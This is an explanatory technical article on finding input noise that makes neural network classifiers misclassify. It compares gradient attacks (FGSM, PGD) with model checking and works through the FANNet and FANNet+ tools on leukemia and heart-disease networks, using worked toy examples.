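# Finding the Noise Patterns That Make a Neural Network Misclassify, by Model Checking and Probabilistic Verification

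## Noise, misclassification and two ways to search for it

A neural network classifier takes an input, which is a list of numbers called features, and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes. The features might be gene measurements and the classes two types of leukemia. Measurements are noisy, and a small change to the features can make a trained network misclassify an input it would otherwise classify correctly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) reported that several kinds of models misclassify, often with high confidence, inputs that differ only slightly from ones they classify correctly.

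Researchers look for such noise in two broad ways. A gradient-based attack follows the slope of the network's error toward an input it misclassifies. This is fast and works on large image classifiers, but it can miss noise that causes errors. Model checking searches every possibility within a stated bound, and a search that finishes produces either an example of failure or a proof that none exists within that bound. Computer scientists developed it from the early 1980s to find faults in circuits and software. *FANNet* (Naseer, Minhas and colleagues, 2019) applied it to noisy network inputs. Probabilistic verification goes further by computing or estimating what share of the allowed noise causes errors.

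### How a small network computes a class

In a fully connected feed-forward network, neurons sit in layers, each neuron takes in the outputs of every neuron in the layer before, and nothing loops back. Naseer, Hasan and Shafique (2023), in *Scaling Model Checking for DNN Analysis via State-Space Reduction and Input Segmentation*, split the work of a layer into two steps. Neuron j first computes a weighted sum:

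yⱼ = bⱼ + Σᵢ wᵢⱼ xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the output of neuron i in the previous layer (for the first hidden layer, feature i of the input), wᵢⱼ is the weight on the connection, and bⱼ is the constant bias. A hidden neuron then applies an activation function, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), xⱼ = max(0, yⱼ), which replaces negative values with zero. The output layer has one neuron per class, and the network outputs the class with the highest score. Training sets the weights and biases, which stay fixed during the search for noise.

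A toy network with one feature x, two hidden neurons and two classes illustrates all of this. The hidden neurons compute h₁ = max(0, x − 90) and h₂ = max(0, 99 − x). Class A always scores 7, and class B scores 0.5h₁ + 2h₂. For x = 100, the hidden values are 10 and 0, so B scores 5 and the network outputs A, which we assume is correct.

### Noise on raw values and on normalized ones

Most networks do not receive raw measurements. A preprocessing step first normalizes each feature, rescaling it to a common range such as 0 to 1, and most work on attacks and verification adds its noise after that step. It then limits the noise with a norm, which is a single number for the size of a whole pattern of changes Δx₁, Δx₂ and so on:

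- The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, |Δx₁| + |Δx₂| + …
- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, √(Δx₁² + Δx₂² + …).
- The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, max |Δxᵢ|.

The pattern (0.03, −0.04) has an L1 size of 0.07, an L2 size of 0.05 and an L-infinity size of 0.04. An L-infinity bound lets every feature change by the full amount at once. It allows every pattern that an L1 or L2 bound of the same value allows, and more.

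Naseer (2024), in *Establishing Formal Behavioral Guarantees for Trained Neural Networks*, objects that real noise affects the raw values, before normalization, and that the same bound on normalized values can allow very different relative changes in features with different ranges. Suppose a seed input (the correctly classified input to which noise is added) has two features with raw values of 10,000 and 100. If the first feature ranges from 0 to 20,000 across the data and the second from 0 to 1,000, the normalized values are 0.5 and 0.1. A change of 0.01 in the normalized value is then 200 raw units for the first feature, or 2% of its value, and 10 raw units for the second, or 10% of its value. The same bound therefore assumes that the instrument measuring the second feature can be off by five times as much, relative to the value it measures.

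Naseer's alternative is relative noise, which states each change as a percentage p of the raw value:

Δxᵢ = 0.01 × p × xᵢ

At 2%, the two features move by 200 and by 2 before normalization. Scaling noise to the raw value suits measurements whose error grows with their size, but a feature with a raw value of zero receives no noise at any percentage, so a perfectly black pixel could never change.

### Counterexamples and the growth of the noise grid

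A noise pattern is a vector of changes to an input, with one entry per feature. It is a counterexample if it lies within the allowed bounds and makes the network misclassify the seed input. A network N is robust at a seed input x for a given bound if no counterexample exists, that is, if N(x + η) = N(x) for every noise pattern η within that bound. Noise tolerance is the largest bound at which the network is robust at every input tested.

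For the toy network, with a seed value of 100, each percent of relative noise is one unit, and a search up to ±3% in whole percents has seven cases:

| Noise | x | h₁ | h₂ | Score of A | Score of B | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3% | 97 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 7.5 | B (wrong) |
| −2% | 98 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 6 | A |
| −1% | 99 | 9 | 0 | 7 | 4.5 | A |
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 7 | 5 | A |
| +1% | 101 | 11 | 0 | 7 | 5.5 | A |
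| +2% | 102 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 6 | A |
| +3% | 103 | 13 | 0 | 7 | 6.5 | A |

There is one counterexample, −3%, and the noise tolerance in whole percents is 2%.

Real inputs have more features, which multiplies the number of cases. Whole-percent noise up to ±D gives each feature 2D + 1 possible values, counting zero, so k features have a finite set of (2D + 1)^k noise patterns, called the noise grid. Five features at ±1% have 3⁵ = 243 patterns. At ±11%, the tolerance that Naseer, Minhas and colleagues estimated for a leukemia classifier reading five genes, the grid has 23⁵ = 6,436,343. A sixth feature would raise that to about 148 million, and half-percent steps on the original five would raise it to about 185 million. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features, and even at ±1% its grid has roughly 10³⁷⁴ patterns. That is too many to try one by one, which is the main reason attacks exist and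 also the reason formal methods need a better approach than looping through the grid.

### Following the gradient: FGSM and PGD

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, a number that grows as the network's scores move away from the correct class. An attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows which direction to change each feature to raise the loss, and how fast the loss would rise for a small change. Standard training software computes this gradient in one backward pass.

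The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, comes from Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 paper. Their starting point is a plain weighted sum, w · x. If no feature may change by more than ε, the change that raises the sum most is to push every feature by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. With n features and an average weight of size m, the sum grows by εmn. A change of 0.01 per pixel looks like nothing, but over 784 pixels with an average weight of 0.1 it adds up to 0.78. A deep network is no weighted sum, so FGSM treats the loss as if it were a straight-line function near the seed input and applies the same rule:

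η = ε · sign(∇J)

where ∇J is the gradient of the loss J at the seed input. In practice the attack runs the network forward to get the loss, runs it backward to get the gradient, keeps only the plus or minus sign for each feature, multiplies by ε and adds the result to the input. That is all. With ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits whose pixels run from 0 to 1, Goodfellow and colleagues drove a shallow classifier to an error rate of 99.9%.

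The method finds the most damaging change exactly for logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve. For deeper models, it only approximates that change. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the method's designers wanted speed and were not trying to find the smallest possible perturbation.

FGSM fails on the toy network. At x = 100 only h₁ is active, so B's score rises with x and the gradient points upward. With a 3% bound, FGSM jumps to x = 103, where B scores 6.5, still short of 7. The counterexample is at the other end of the range.

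Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many small steps instead of one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write each step as

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇J) )

with the gradient taken afresh at the current point x(t). A run goes as follows:

1. Start at the seed input, or at a random point within the allowed bounds.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and move every feature by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
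3. Project back, which is the job of Π: for an L-infinity bound, clip any feature that has left its allowed range to the nearest edge.
4. Repeat until the class changes, the loss levels off or the budget of steps runs out.
5. Restart from another random point and do it again.

FGSM is PGD with a single step from the seed and α = ε. On the toy network, PGD from the seed does no better than FGSM, because it moves to 101, 102 and then 103, and stays there. Restarting from random points can find the error. Below x = 99 the second hidden neuron switches on and the slope reverses, so any run that starts there moves down to 97, where the error is. A uniformly random start has a one in three chance of landing below 99, and the probability that ten such starts all miss is less than 2%.

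Finding an error by following the gradient can be much harder with hundreds of input features than with one, because the starting points that lead to an error may occupy only a tiny fraction of the search region. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They reasonably took this as evidence that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but conceded that it does not rule out isolated points with far higher loss.

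### Model checking

*Model Checking* (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009) describes a method that represents a system as a graph of states, expresses a property in a precise language, and searches the graph to decide whether the property holds. A state is a snapshot of everything relevant about the system at one moment, and a transition is a permitted move from one state to the next. A path is a sequence of states connected by transitions. If the property fails, the checker normally returns a path that shows the failure, and "counterexample" originally meant such a path.

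*Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003) works through the standard illustration, in which two programs share one resource. The state is 00 when neither program is using the resource, 01 when the first is, 10 when the second is, and 11 when both are. The system starts in 00 and can move from there to 01 or 10 and back. Properties use temporal operators, which are words about time with exact meanings. "Globally p" holds on a path if p is true in every state, and "eventually p" holds if p is true in at least one. The safety requirement is "globally, not both at once". A search from 00 reaches 01 and 10 but never 11, so the property holds. If a faulty transition from 10 to 11 is added, the checker returns the path 00, 10, 11, which violates the property. The property "eventually, the first program gets the resource" fails even without the fault, because the system could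 alternate between 00 and 10 forever.

A classifier can be modeled this way with very few time steps. Naseer and colleagues describe a model in which the initial state leads to one state for every pairing of a noise pattern with an output class. Two features with noise of either 0 or 1 give four noise patterns, so two classes give eight pairings, and the initial state brings the total to nine states. The property is "globally, the output class is the correct class". A path from the initial state to a state with the wrong class includes the noise pattern that caused the misclassification.

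Model checking is hard when there are many states, a difficulty Clarke and colleagues call the state explosion problem. A counter with n bits has 2ⁿ states, and the noise grid grows in the same way. The first model checkers listed states one at a time and, according to Biere and colleagues, could handle a few million. The five-gene grid at ±11% is already about that size.

Symbolic model checking uses a formula to represent a whole set of states instead of listing them one by one. If two yes-or-no variables can take the combinations 11, 01 and 10, the formula "v₁ or v₂" covers all three. This made it possible to check circuits with 10²⁰ states and more. For a neural network, the same method means treating the noise as an unknown within its bounds and reasoning about all its possible values together.

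Bounded model checking limits the length of the paths instead. It writes a formula that is satisfiable exactly when some path of at most k steps from the start breaks the property, and passes it to a solver. A SAT solver handles yes-or-no variables, while an SMT solver also handles the arithmetic needed for a network's weights. Any values that satisfy the formula are a counterexample. If none exist, the user raises k and tries again. In general, a failed search doesn't rule out counterexamples on longer paths until k reaches what Biere and colleagues call the completeness threshold, which for a "globally" property is the number of steps needed to reach every reachable state. When a classifier is checked on one seed input at a time, the class does not change once the network has computed it, so Naseer and colleagues can treat a short bounded search as complete.

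### What a failed search proves

When an attack finds a counterexample, anyone can confirm it by adding the noise and running the network. If it finds nothing, we know only that the paths it followed up the slope ended at correctly classified points. FGSM found nothing on the toy network with a 3% bound, even though the network was not robust. An exhaustive search that finishes without finding a counterexample has checked every noise pattern within its bound, so none of them causes a misclassification. If the search runs out of time first, finding nothing is inconclusive, as it is for an attack.

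Such a proof covers only the set searched. The toy network has no counterexample at whole percents up to ±2%, but if the noise can take fractional values, −2.7% gives B a score of 7.05. A search over whole percents with a bound of 2.8% would stop at 2% and miss this counterexample.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a region safe when the region contains a counterexample. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every query with a proof or a true counterexample. Some authors define completeness more loosely. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier complete if it answers "true" whenever the property is true. By that definition, as the paper points out, an attack that reports "safe" whenever it finds no counterexample is complete. It is also unsound, so its "safe" answers do not establish that a region is safe.

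Verifying even ReLU networks is NP-complete, so the running time of every known complete method can grow extremely fast in the worst case. Many tools therefore give up completeness and keep soundness. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), the way to do this with the least computation is interval bound propagation, which carries a lower and an upper limit for each neuron through the layers. In the toy network, noise of up to ±2% puts x between 98 and 102. Then h₁ is at most 12 and h₂ at most 1, so B's score is at most 0.5 × 12 + 2 × 1 = 8. Since 8 exceeds 7, the method cannot prove safety, although B's true maximum over that range is 6. The bound is too high because it combines the worst h₁ with the worst h₂, and no single x produces both. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network decisions, describes this outcome as a "don't know" state.

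Branch and bound, the usual way to restore completeness, splits the region and repeats the analysis on each part. The toy range can be split at 99, where the second neuron switches on. From 98 to 99, B scores at most 0.5 × 9 + 2 × 1 = 6.5, and from 99 to 102 it scores at most 6. Both bounds are below 7, so the proof is complete with two pieces. In a network with thousands of neurons, the number of pieces can double with each split, which accounts for most of the running time.

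Programming errors can also make a verifier unsound, and the field has begun to test for them. SoundnessBench, a benchmark in the annual competition for network verifiers, contains only cases that have a counterexample, and in some of them the counterexample is deliberately hard for PGD to find. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) notes that a verifier that declares one of these cases safe probably has a bug. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules that give 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and deduct 150 for a wrong answer. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce an input that demonstrates it, and that input must now lie strictly within the stated bounds. Earlier editions allowed a small tolerance,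 so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it with a point just outside the bounds, and both could count as right.

A sound proof about a neural network may not hold for the deployed version. Most verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds at every step, which makes its result depend on the order of operations. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ evaluated from left to right gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. If the subtraction comes first, the result is 1. Szász and colleagues built networks that exploit such differences to change their behavior in a chosen computing environment, and every verifier they tested failed to bound the deployed networks' outputs correctly.

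## FANNet: enumerating noise patterns for a leukemia classifier

Naseer and colleagues released FANNet (Formal Analysis of Neural Networks) in December 2019 and presented it the following year at DATE, a European conference on electronic design. FANNet rewrites a trained classifier as a model for the model checker nuXmv and searches for whole-percent noise that makes the network misclassify a seed input. Each time it finds such a noise pattern, it records the pattern, excludes it and searches again. The collected patterns give some indication of which classes and features noise affects most.

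### Writing a network as an nuXmv model

nuXmv takes models in a language called SMV. The user declares variables, gives the values each one may take, defines other quantities from them and states a property. FANNet enters the trained weights as constants and declares a noise variable for each feature, with a range such as −11 to 11. The model then adds the relative noise to the raw values, normalizes the result with the mean and standard deviation of the training data, and computes the class as the network would.

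A new toy network, this time with two features, is small enough to check on paper. Both features have a seed value of 100, so 1% of noise is one unit. The hidden neurons are h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 5) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁). The network outputs class A if h₁ ≥ h₂ and class B otherwise. Without noise, h₁ is 5 and h₂ is 0, so the class is A, which is the correct one. In SMV, the network and noise of up to ±2% take a few lines:

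```
MODULE main
VAR
  p1 : -2..2;
  p2 : -2..2;
DEFINE
  x1 := 100 + p1;
  x2 := 100 + p2;
  h1 := (x1 - x2 + 5 > 0) ? x1 - x2 + 5 : 0;
  h2 := (x2 - x1 > 0) ? x2 - x1 : 0;
LTLSPEC G (h1 >= h2)
```

The last line is the property, and G stands for "globally". Since p1 and p2 can be any whole numbers in their ranges, the property requires class A for all 25 noise patterns.

A FANNet model with n noise patterns and C classes has 1 + nC states, made up of an initial state and one state for each pairing of a pattern with a class. Naseer and colleagues give the number of transitions as nC(nC + 1). For the toy network at ±2%, this gives 51 states and 2,550 transitions. A two-class network with five noisy features at ±11% has 12,872,687 states and about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ transitions. Hidden neurons add no states, because the model goes directly from a noise pattern to a class, but they add to the arithmetic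 needed for each transition.

It is not entirely clear how FANNet's search works. Naseer describes it in one place as explicit-state model checking, which lists states one at a time, and in another as bounded model checking with an SMT solver. Perhaps the model lists each noise option separately and the solver does the arithmetic.

### Three properties and a shrinking bound

FANNet checks three properties of the model:

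- **P1:** with no noise, the class is correct.
- **P2:** with every noise pattern in the bounds, the class is correct.
- **P3:** with every noise pattern in the bounds, the class is correct or the pattern is already on the list of known counterexamples.

P1 guards against mistakes in translating the network into the nuXmv model. If someone has copied a weight into the wrong place, a proof about the model does not apply to the network. P1 is a modest safeguard, because a faulty model can assign the same classes as the network to a few dozen noise-free inputs and still differ from it elsewhere. Comparing the output scores as well as the classes would catch more errors.

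P2 is the robustness property. FANNet starts with a large noise bound, at which P2 is expected to fail, and lowers the bound until P2 holds for every seed input. That bound is the noise tolerance. Lower bounds don't need to be checked, because each grid contains all the smaller ones.

For the toy network, only the gap x₂ − x₁ matters. When the gap is between 0 and 5, h₂ equals the gap and h₁ equals 5 minus the gap, so the class changes to B once the gap exceeds 2.5. In whole percents, that means a gap of 3 or more:

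| Noise on x₁ | x₂ −2% | x₂ −1% | x₂ 0% | x₂ +1% | x₂ +2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2% | A | A | A | B | B |
| −1% | A | A | A | A | B |
| 0% | A | A | A | A | A |
| +1% | A | A | A | A | A |
| +2% | A | A | A | A | A |

If FANNet starts at ±3%, P2 fails, with 10 counterexamples among 49 patterns. It fails again at ±2%, where the counterexamples are (−2, 1), (−1, 2) and (−2, 2), with the noise on x₁ written first. At ±1% the gap is never more than 2, so none of the nine patterns is a counterexample and the tolerance is 1%.

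### Blocking the patterns already found

A model checker normally stops at the first counterexample, and running P2 again might just return the same one. P3 avoids this by making an exception for known patterns. Suppose the first run returns (−2, 1). The property for the second run is then

```
LTLSPEC G (h1 >= h2 | (p1 = -2 & p2 = 1))
```

where the vertical bar means "or". To violate it, a pattern must produce the wrong class and must also satisfy the blocking constraint "not (p₁ = −2 and p₂ = 1)". Enumerating all the counterexamples takes four runs:

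| Run | Blocking constraint added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | (−2, 1) |
| 2 | not (p₁ = −2 and p₂ = 1) | (−1, 2) |
| 3 | not (p₁ = −1 and p₂ = 2) | (−2, 2) |
| 4 | not (p₁ = −2 and p₂ = 2) | P3 holds |

Each run keeps the earlier constraints, so the fourth run includes all three. It finds no further pattern, which proves that the list is complete. nuXmv might find the patterns in a different order, but the final list would be the same. Each constraint removes exactly one pattern, so FANNet needs another run to find (−2, 2) after finding (−2, 1), though a person would guess at once that (−2, 2) fails too, since it only widens the gap.

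In Naseer's dissertation, the pseudocode joins the two conditions of P3 with "or", but the diagram beside it uses "and not". The pseudocode is the version to follow when rebuilding this, because with "and not" the property would fail again on every pattern already found.

FANNet also reuses patterns across seed inputs. It tries each recorded pattern on the remaining inputs and adds it to their lists so that nuXmv returns only new patterns. After that, an input that passes P3 has no new counterexamples but may still have old ones, so only P2 can show that the input is robust.

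### Why the enumeration ends on a grid

Each run on a grid either removes one pattern or ends the process, so a grid of n patterns needs at most n + 1 runs. There is no such limit for real-valued noise. After FANNet blocks (−2, 2), the solver can return (−2, 1.99), then (−2, 1.999), and so on. Any point with a gap above 2.5 has infinitely many other counterexamples next to it, and blocking that point removes none of them. A method for continuous noise has to exclude whole regions at once to finish.

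Even on a grid, the guarantee can be of little practical use. Five features at ±40% have 81⁵ noise patterns, or about 3.5 billion. If 1% of them were counterexamples, a full list would take about 35 million runs, each with a longer property than the one before. Naseer says the aim was to explore the network's properties with the counterexamples obtained, not to search for them exhaustively. FANNet's findings about classes and features are therefore less well supported than its tolerance figures, because they rest on incomplete lists of counterexamples rather than exhaustive searches of the grid.

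### What falls between the grid points

Restricting noise to whole percents can also change the tolerance. With noise of up to ±D% on both toy features, the widest possible gap is 2D, so the network starts to misclassify when 2D exceeds 2.5. A gap of exactly 2.5 is a tie, which A wins, so the tolerance with continuous noise is 1.25%. Whole-percent and half-percent steps both give 1%, while quarter-percent steps give the correct 1.25%.

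The toy network's worst case is always the corner where x₁ falls and x₂ rises, each by the full amount, and that corner is a grid point. So if the network passes at ±1% in whole percents, it also passes for every fractional noise up to ±1%.

Other networks can fail between grid points. Take one feature with a seed value of 100 and three hidden neurons that combine into

s = ReLU(x − 100.2) − 2·ReLU(x − 100.5) + ReLU(x − 100.8)

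The value of s is 0 at every whole number, but it spikes between 100.2 and 100.8, with a peak of 0.3 at 100.5. If the network outputs the wrong class whenever s exceeds 0.1, a whole-percent search will find no error, whatever the noise bound, although noise of just over 0.3% causes one. Training is unlikely to produce a spike that fits so neatly between whole numbers, but a whole-percent search cannot rule one out, and the tolerances FANNet reports hold only for whole-percent noise.

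### Reading sensitivity from the counterexamples

In all three toy counterexamples, the noise on x₁ is negative and the noise on x₂ is positive. Because the list is complete, this proves that within ±2%, no misclassification involves positive noise on x₁ or negative noise on x₂. FANNet uses this kind of evidence to assess input node sensitivity, which is how much noise on one feature, in one direction, contributes to misclassification.

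The result applies only to the bound searched. At ±4%, the pattern (1, 4) has a gap of 3 and is a counterexample. Its positive noise on x₁ makes the error harder to reach, but the noise on x₂ is now large enough to cause it anyway. So how often positive noise on x₁ appears among the counterexamples would be weak evidence of whether it contributes to the error.

Whether a feature counts as sensitive also depends on whether the other features are noisy. Naseer's formal definition of sensitivity adds noise to one feature and leaves the rest alone. By that definition, both toy features are insensitive at ±2%, since noise on either one alone opens a gap of at most 2, but noise on both together produces three errors. FANNet adds noise to all features at once, so its lists describe combinations and can include a feature that looks harmless when tested alone.

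### The leukemia classifier

The test case was a network that distinguishes two types of leukemia, acute lymphoblastic (ALL) and acute myeloid (AML), from gene measurements. The dataset has 72 samples with 7,129 attributes each, split into 38 for training and 34 for testing. Khan's *Backpropagation-based Multi Layer Perceptron Neural Networks*, a page of MATLAB code that uses the same data, lists 27 ALL and 11 AML samples in the training set, and 20 and 14 in the test set. ALL makes up 71% of the training data.

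Naseer and colleagues selected five genes with a method called minimum redundancy maximum relevance, which favors features that help separate the classes without duplicating one another. They trained a network with layers of 6, 20 and 2 neurons for 80 passes over the data. It correctly classified every training sample and 32 of the 34 test samples (94.12%).

The classifier uses five genes but has six input neurons. The sixth is probably a constant that supplies the bias of the hidden neurons. *Optimized SMT-based model checking for trained DNN analysis*, the group's code repository, lists the leukemia network as 5-20-2 with 160 parameters. Without biases, a 5-20-2 network has 140 weights, while a sixth input brings the total to 6 × 20 + 20 × 2 = 160. Naseer's later plots of node sensitivity also show only five input nodes. The group's 2023 paper gives 141 parameters, which matches neither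 count. The sixth input matters because, if it is a constant, any noise on it would distort the network itself rather than a measurement.

FANNet found no counterexample within ±11% noise for any test input that the network classified correctly without noise. Applying this noise range to the five genes gives about 206 million noisy versions of the 32 inputs.

The most fragile input sets the tolerance, and most of the others withstood far more noise. When Naseer and colleagues checked the 32 inputs at larger bounds for their 2023 paper, 3 had a counterexample at ±20%, 5 at ±30% and 8 at ±40%. The other 24 had none at ±40%. The 11% figure doesn't show this spread, and a doctor might find it more useful to know which patients' samples are fragile. The figure also comes from one trained network and 32 samples, so it is weak evidence of how a retrained network, or this one with new patients, would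 behave.

Every misclassification that FANNet found turned an AML sample into ALL. Naseer and colleagues linked this to the training data, in which ALL is the majority class, and called it training bias (later robustness bias). The explanation is plausible because a network that has seen few AML samples may draw its boundary too close to them. But the abstract goes too far in claiming that the results "confirm the biasness of the available training dataset". A count of the samples already shows the imbalance, and the noise analysis adds that the network's errors run in the direction one would expect from it. To show that the imbalance caused those errors, the researchers would have needed at least a comparison network trained on balanced data. The five chosen genes might also separate the classes unevenly for reasons unrelated to the number of samples.

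The evidence on individual genes is weaker. No counterexample on the list had positive noise on the fifth input, i5, and positive noise on i2 was more common than negative. But the list included only the patterns nuXmv returned before the researchers stopped. A solver does not sample at random, and its search order could easily favor one sign. Restricting i5's noise to positive values and checking P2 again would have settled the question for that input, because a pass would have proved that no such counterexample existed. The faster successor, FANNet+, later collected a longer list that included some counterexamples with positive noise on i5, and the group changed its description of the node from insensitive to relatively insensitive.

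Naseer suggests that such knowledge could guide the design of measuring equipment, with the most expensive measurements reserved for the sensitive inputs. An incomplete list of noise patterns is risky for this purpose, because the missing patterns may be the ones that involve the cheaply measured inputs.

### Comparison with testing every pattern in MATLAB

This grid is small enough to run the network on every noise pattern, which gives the same guarantee as model checking. Naseer and colleagues compared the two methods on the leukemia network, using the same seed inputs and noise bounds from 1% to 7%. Their MATLAB program built a matrix of all the noise combinations before testing them, while nuXmv selected combinations during the search.

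MATLAB was considerably faster, but nuXmv's running time and memory use grew more slowly as the bound increased. The researchers concluded from these trends that the advantage of model checking would be more prominent for larger networks.

The experiment varied the noise bound but kept the network the same, so it does not support that conclusion about network size. The memory result also depends heavily on how they wrote the test. At ±7% there are 15⁵ = 759,375 patterns, and storing them all in a double-precision matrix takes about 30 megabytes. A loop that generated one pattern at a time would need almost no memory at any bound.

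FANNet was still slow at the bounds that mattered, despite the slower growth in its running time. In later timings by Naseer and colleagues, at bounds between 11% and 15%, its average time to verify one seed input of this network reached about 2.4 hours. At ±15% the grid has 28.6 million patterns, and with 160 multiplications for each, a direct test needs about 4.6 billion multiplications. Compiled code on an ordinary processor can do that in seconds, so brute force was the better tool for a network with five inputs and whole-percent noise. Model checking can beat brute force only if it avoids going through the patterns individually, and FANNet's model still listed them.

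### Was it the first?

*Incremental Bounded Model Checking of Artificial Neural Networks in CUDA* (Sena, Bessa and colleagues, 2019) applied model checking to neural networks in July 2019, five months before FANNet. Naseer and colleagues nevertheless wrote in 2023 that FANNet was, to the best of their knowledge, the first attempt to do so. Sena and colleagues used a bounded model checker called ESBMC-GPU on networks written for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming graphics processors. One statement in their program limits the search to images within a chosen straight-line distance of a known image, and another requires the class to stay the same. If the second can fail, the checker returns an image that makes it fail. They obtained 28 such images. Their example inputs are 5-by-5 pictures of letters, so the scale was not meaningfully larger than FANNet's.

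Naseer's dissertation claims more narrowly that FANNet was the first *complete* framework for bounded model checking of neural networks with an SMT solver. Naseer classes the earlier CUDA work as incomplete because it replaced the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped activation function, with a lookup table, which can produce false counterexamples. FANNet's ReLU networks need no such approximation. The narrower claim is easier to defend if "complete" refers to the noise grid.

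Exhaustive search around an input predates FANNet. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) describes a method that uses an SMT solver to look for misclassifications in a region around an input, given a family of allowed manipulations. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the method searches a finite region exhaustively, is guaranteed to find a misclassification if one exists, and scales to VGG16, an image classifier much larger than any network FANNet handled. FANNet is more distinctive for searching over relative noise and using the counterexamples as data about the network's weak classes and features.

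## FANNet+: symbolic noise, heart disease and aircraft collision avoidance

FANNet gives every noise pattern its own states, so its models grow as fast as the noise grid. In July 2023, Naseer and colleagues presented a successor, FANNet+, which treats the noise as an unknown and needs only three states for any classifier. They tested it on the leukemia network, a larger network for heart disease, and networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. For the aircraft networks, whose inputs range widely instead of staying close to a seed input, FANNet+ can find errors but cannot prove that none exist.

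### Merging 388,963 states into three

The heart-disease network takes 13 patient attributes and predicts whether the patient's blood vessels are narrowing. Nine are discrete. Naseer and colleagues added noise only to the four continuous attributes, because real noise is more likely to affect them. With noise from −10% to +10% in steps of 1%, each of the four has 21 possible noise values, which gives 21⁴ = 194,481 noise patterns. With two classes, FANNet's formula of 1 + nC gives 388,963 states, and the model has about 1.5 × 10¹¹ transitions.

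Nearly all of these states are redundant, because the robustness property depends only on the class. FANNet+ merges states with the same class, which leaves the initial state, two class states and six transitions. If there are more than two classes, it merges them into "correctly classified" and "misclassified", so there are still three states.

Merging states with the same label is unsafe if one of them can lead to an error later and the other can't. In FANNet's model, every state after the initial one leads to the same set of states, so merging those with the same label is safe. Naseer and colleagues present the merging rule as a conjecture, but for this model it follows from standard theory.

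The merged states no longer list the noise patterns, so the noise bounds need a new home. FANNet+ puts them in the property, which now has two parts joined by "or": the output class is always correct, or the noise eventually leaves its bounds. For the two-feature toy network from the last section, with noise of up to ±2%, a FANNet+ style model would change only the declarations and the last line:

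```
VAR
  p1 : integer;
  p2 : integer;

LTLSPEC (G (h1 >= h2)) |
        (F !(p1 >= -2 & p1 <= 2 & p2 >= -2 & p2 <= 2))
```

F stands for "eventually" and the exclamation mark for "not". To violate this property, a path must keep the noise within its bounds throughout and still reach the wrong class. FANNet looks for the same kind of error, so both tools should give the same answers.

A single move from the initial state reaches every other state, so a short search is enough. Naseer therefore sets the completeness threshold at 2, counting the states on the path.

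### What the solver has to do instead

The problem is not easy even with only three states. Naseer and colleagues acknowledge that moving the bounds into the property makes the property harder to check. The solver now has to show that no noise within the bounds produces the wrong class, and how hard this is depends on the network's hidden neurons.

The toy network shows how. Its class depends only on the gap g = p₂ − p₁, with h₁ = ReLU(5 − g) and h₂ = ReLU(g). A solver can split the problem according to which neurons are active:

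- If g ≤ 0, then h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at least 5, so the class is A.
- If g is between 0 and 5, both neurons are active, and the class is B only if g exceeds 2.5.
- If g ≥ 5, then h₁ is 0 and the class is B.

At ±1%, g is at most 2. This rules out an error in all three cases without the solver checking the nine noise patterns one by one. At ±10%, there are 441 patterns but still only three cases.

But the number of cases can double with each hidden neuron. The heart-disease network has 40, so there could be up to 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) combinations of active and inactive neurons. That is far more than the 194,481 noise patterns, and in the worst case the symbolic search would be slower than trying every pattern. It is usually much faster because small noise can't switch most neurons on or off, and a solver can discard many combinations at once.

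Symbolic noise could also take fractional values, which would catch misclassifications that occur between whole percentages. It is unclear whether FANNet+ allows this, so its noise tolerances are best read as whole-percent results, like FANNet's.

### Results on the heart-disease network

The network has 13 inputs, hidden layers of 20, 10 and 10 neurons, and 2 outputs, with 622 weights and biases in total. Naseer and colleagues trained it on 261 patients and tested it on 42. It was 90% accurate on the training data and 86% accurate on the test data. The 36 test inputs it classified correctly were available as seeds.

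The noise tolerance was below 1%, against 11% for the leukemia network. In whole percents this means zero, since at least one seed input had a counterexample at ±1%. Most of the inputs were much less fragile:

| Noise bound | Seed inputs with a counterexample | Seed inputs with none |
|---|---|---|
| ±2% | 5 | 31 |
| ±5% | 8 | 28 |
| ±8% | 10 | 26 |
| ±10% | 13 | 23 |

For the seed inputs that had no counterexample, the researchers compared the average time each tool took to prove it:

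| Noise bound | Noise patterns | FANNet states | FANNet time | FANNet+ time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1% | 81 | 163 | 430 s | 3.4 s | about 130 times |
| ±2% | 625 | 1,251 | 13,770 s | 4 s | about 3,400 times |
| ±10% | 194,481 | 388,963 | 87,800 s | 15 s | about 5,900 times |

Between ±1% and ±10%, the number of patterns grows 2,400-fold, while FANNet+'s time grows less than fivefold. FANNet's time rises 32-fold from ±1% to ±2%, where the number of patterns grows 8-fold, but only 6-fold from ±2% to ±10%, where the number of patterns grows 311-fold. The second rise may be smaller because a time limit cut off the longest runs, since 87,800 seconds is just over 24 hours. If so, the true speed-up at ±10% would be larger.

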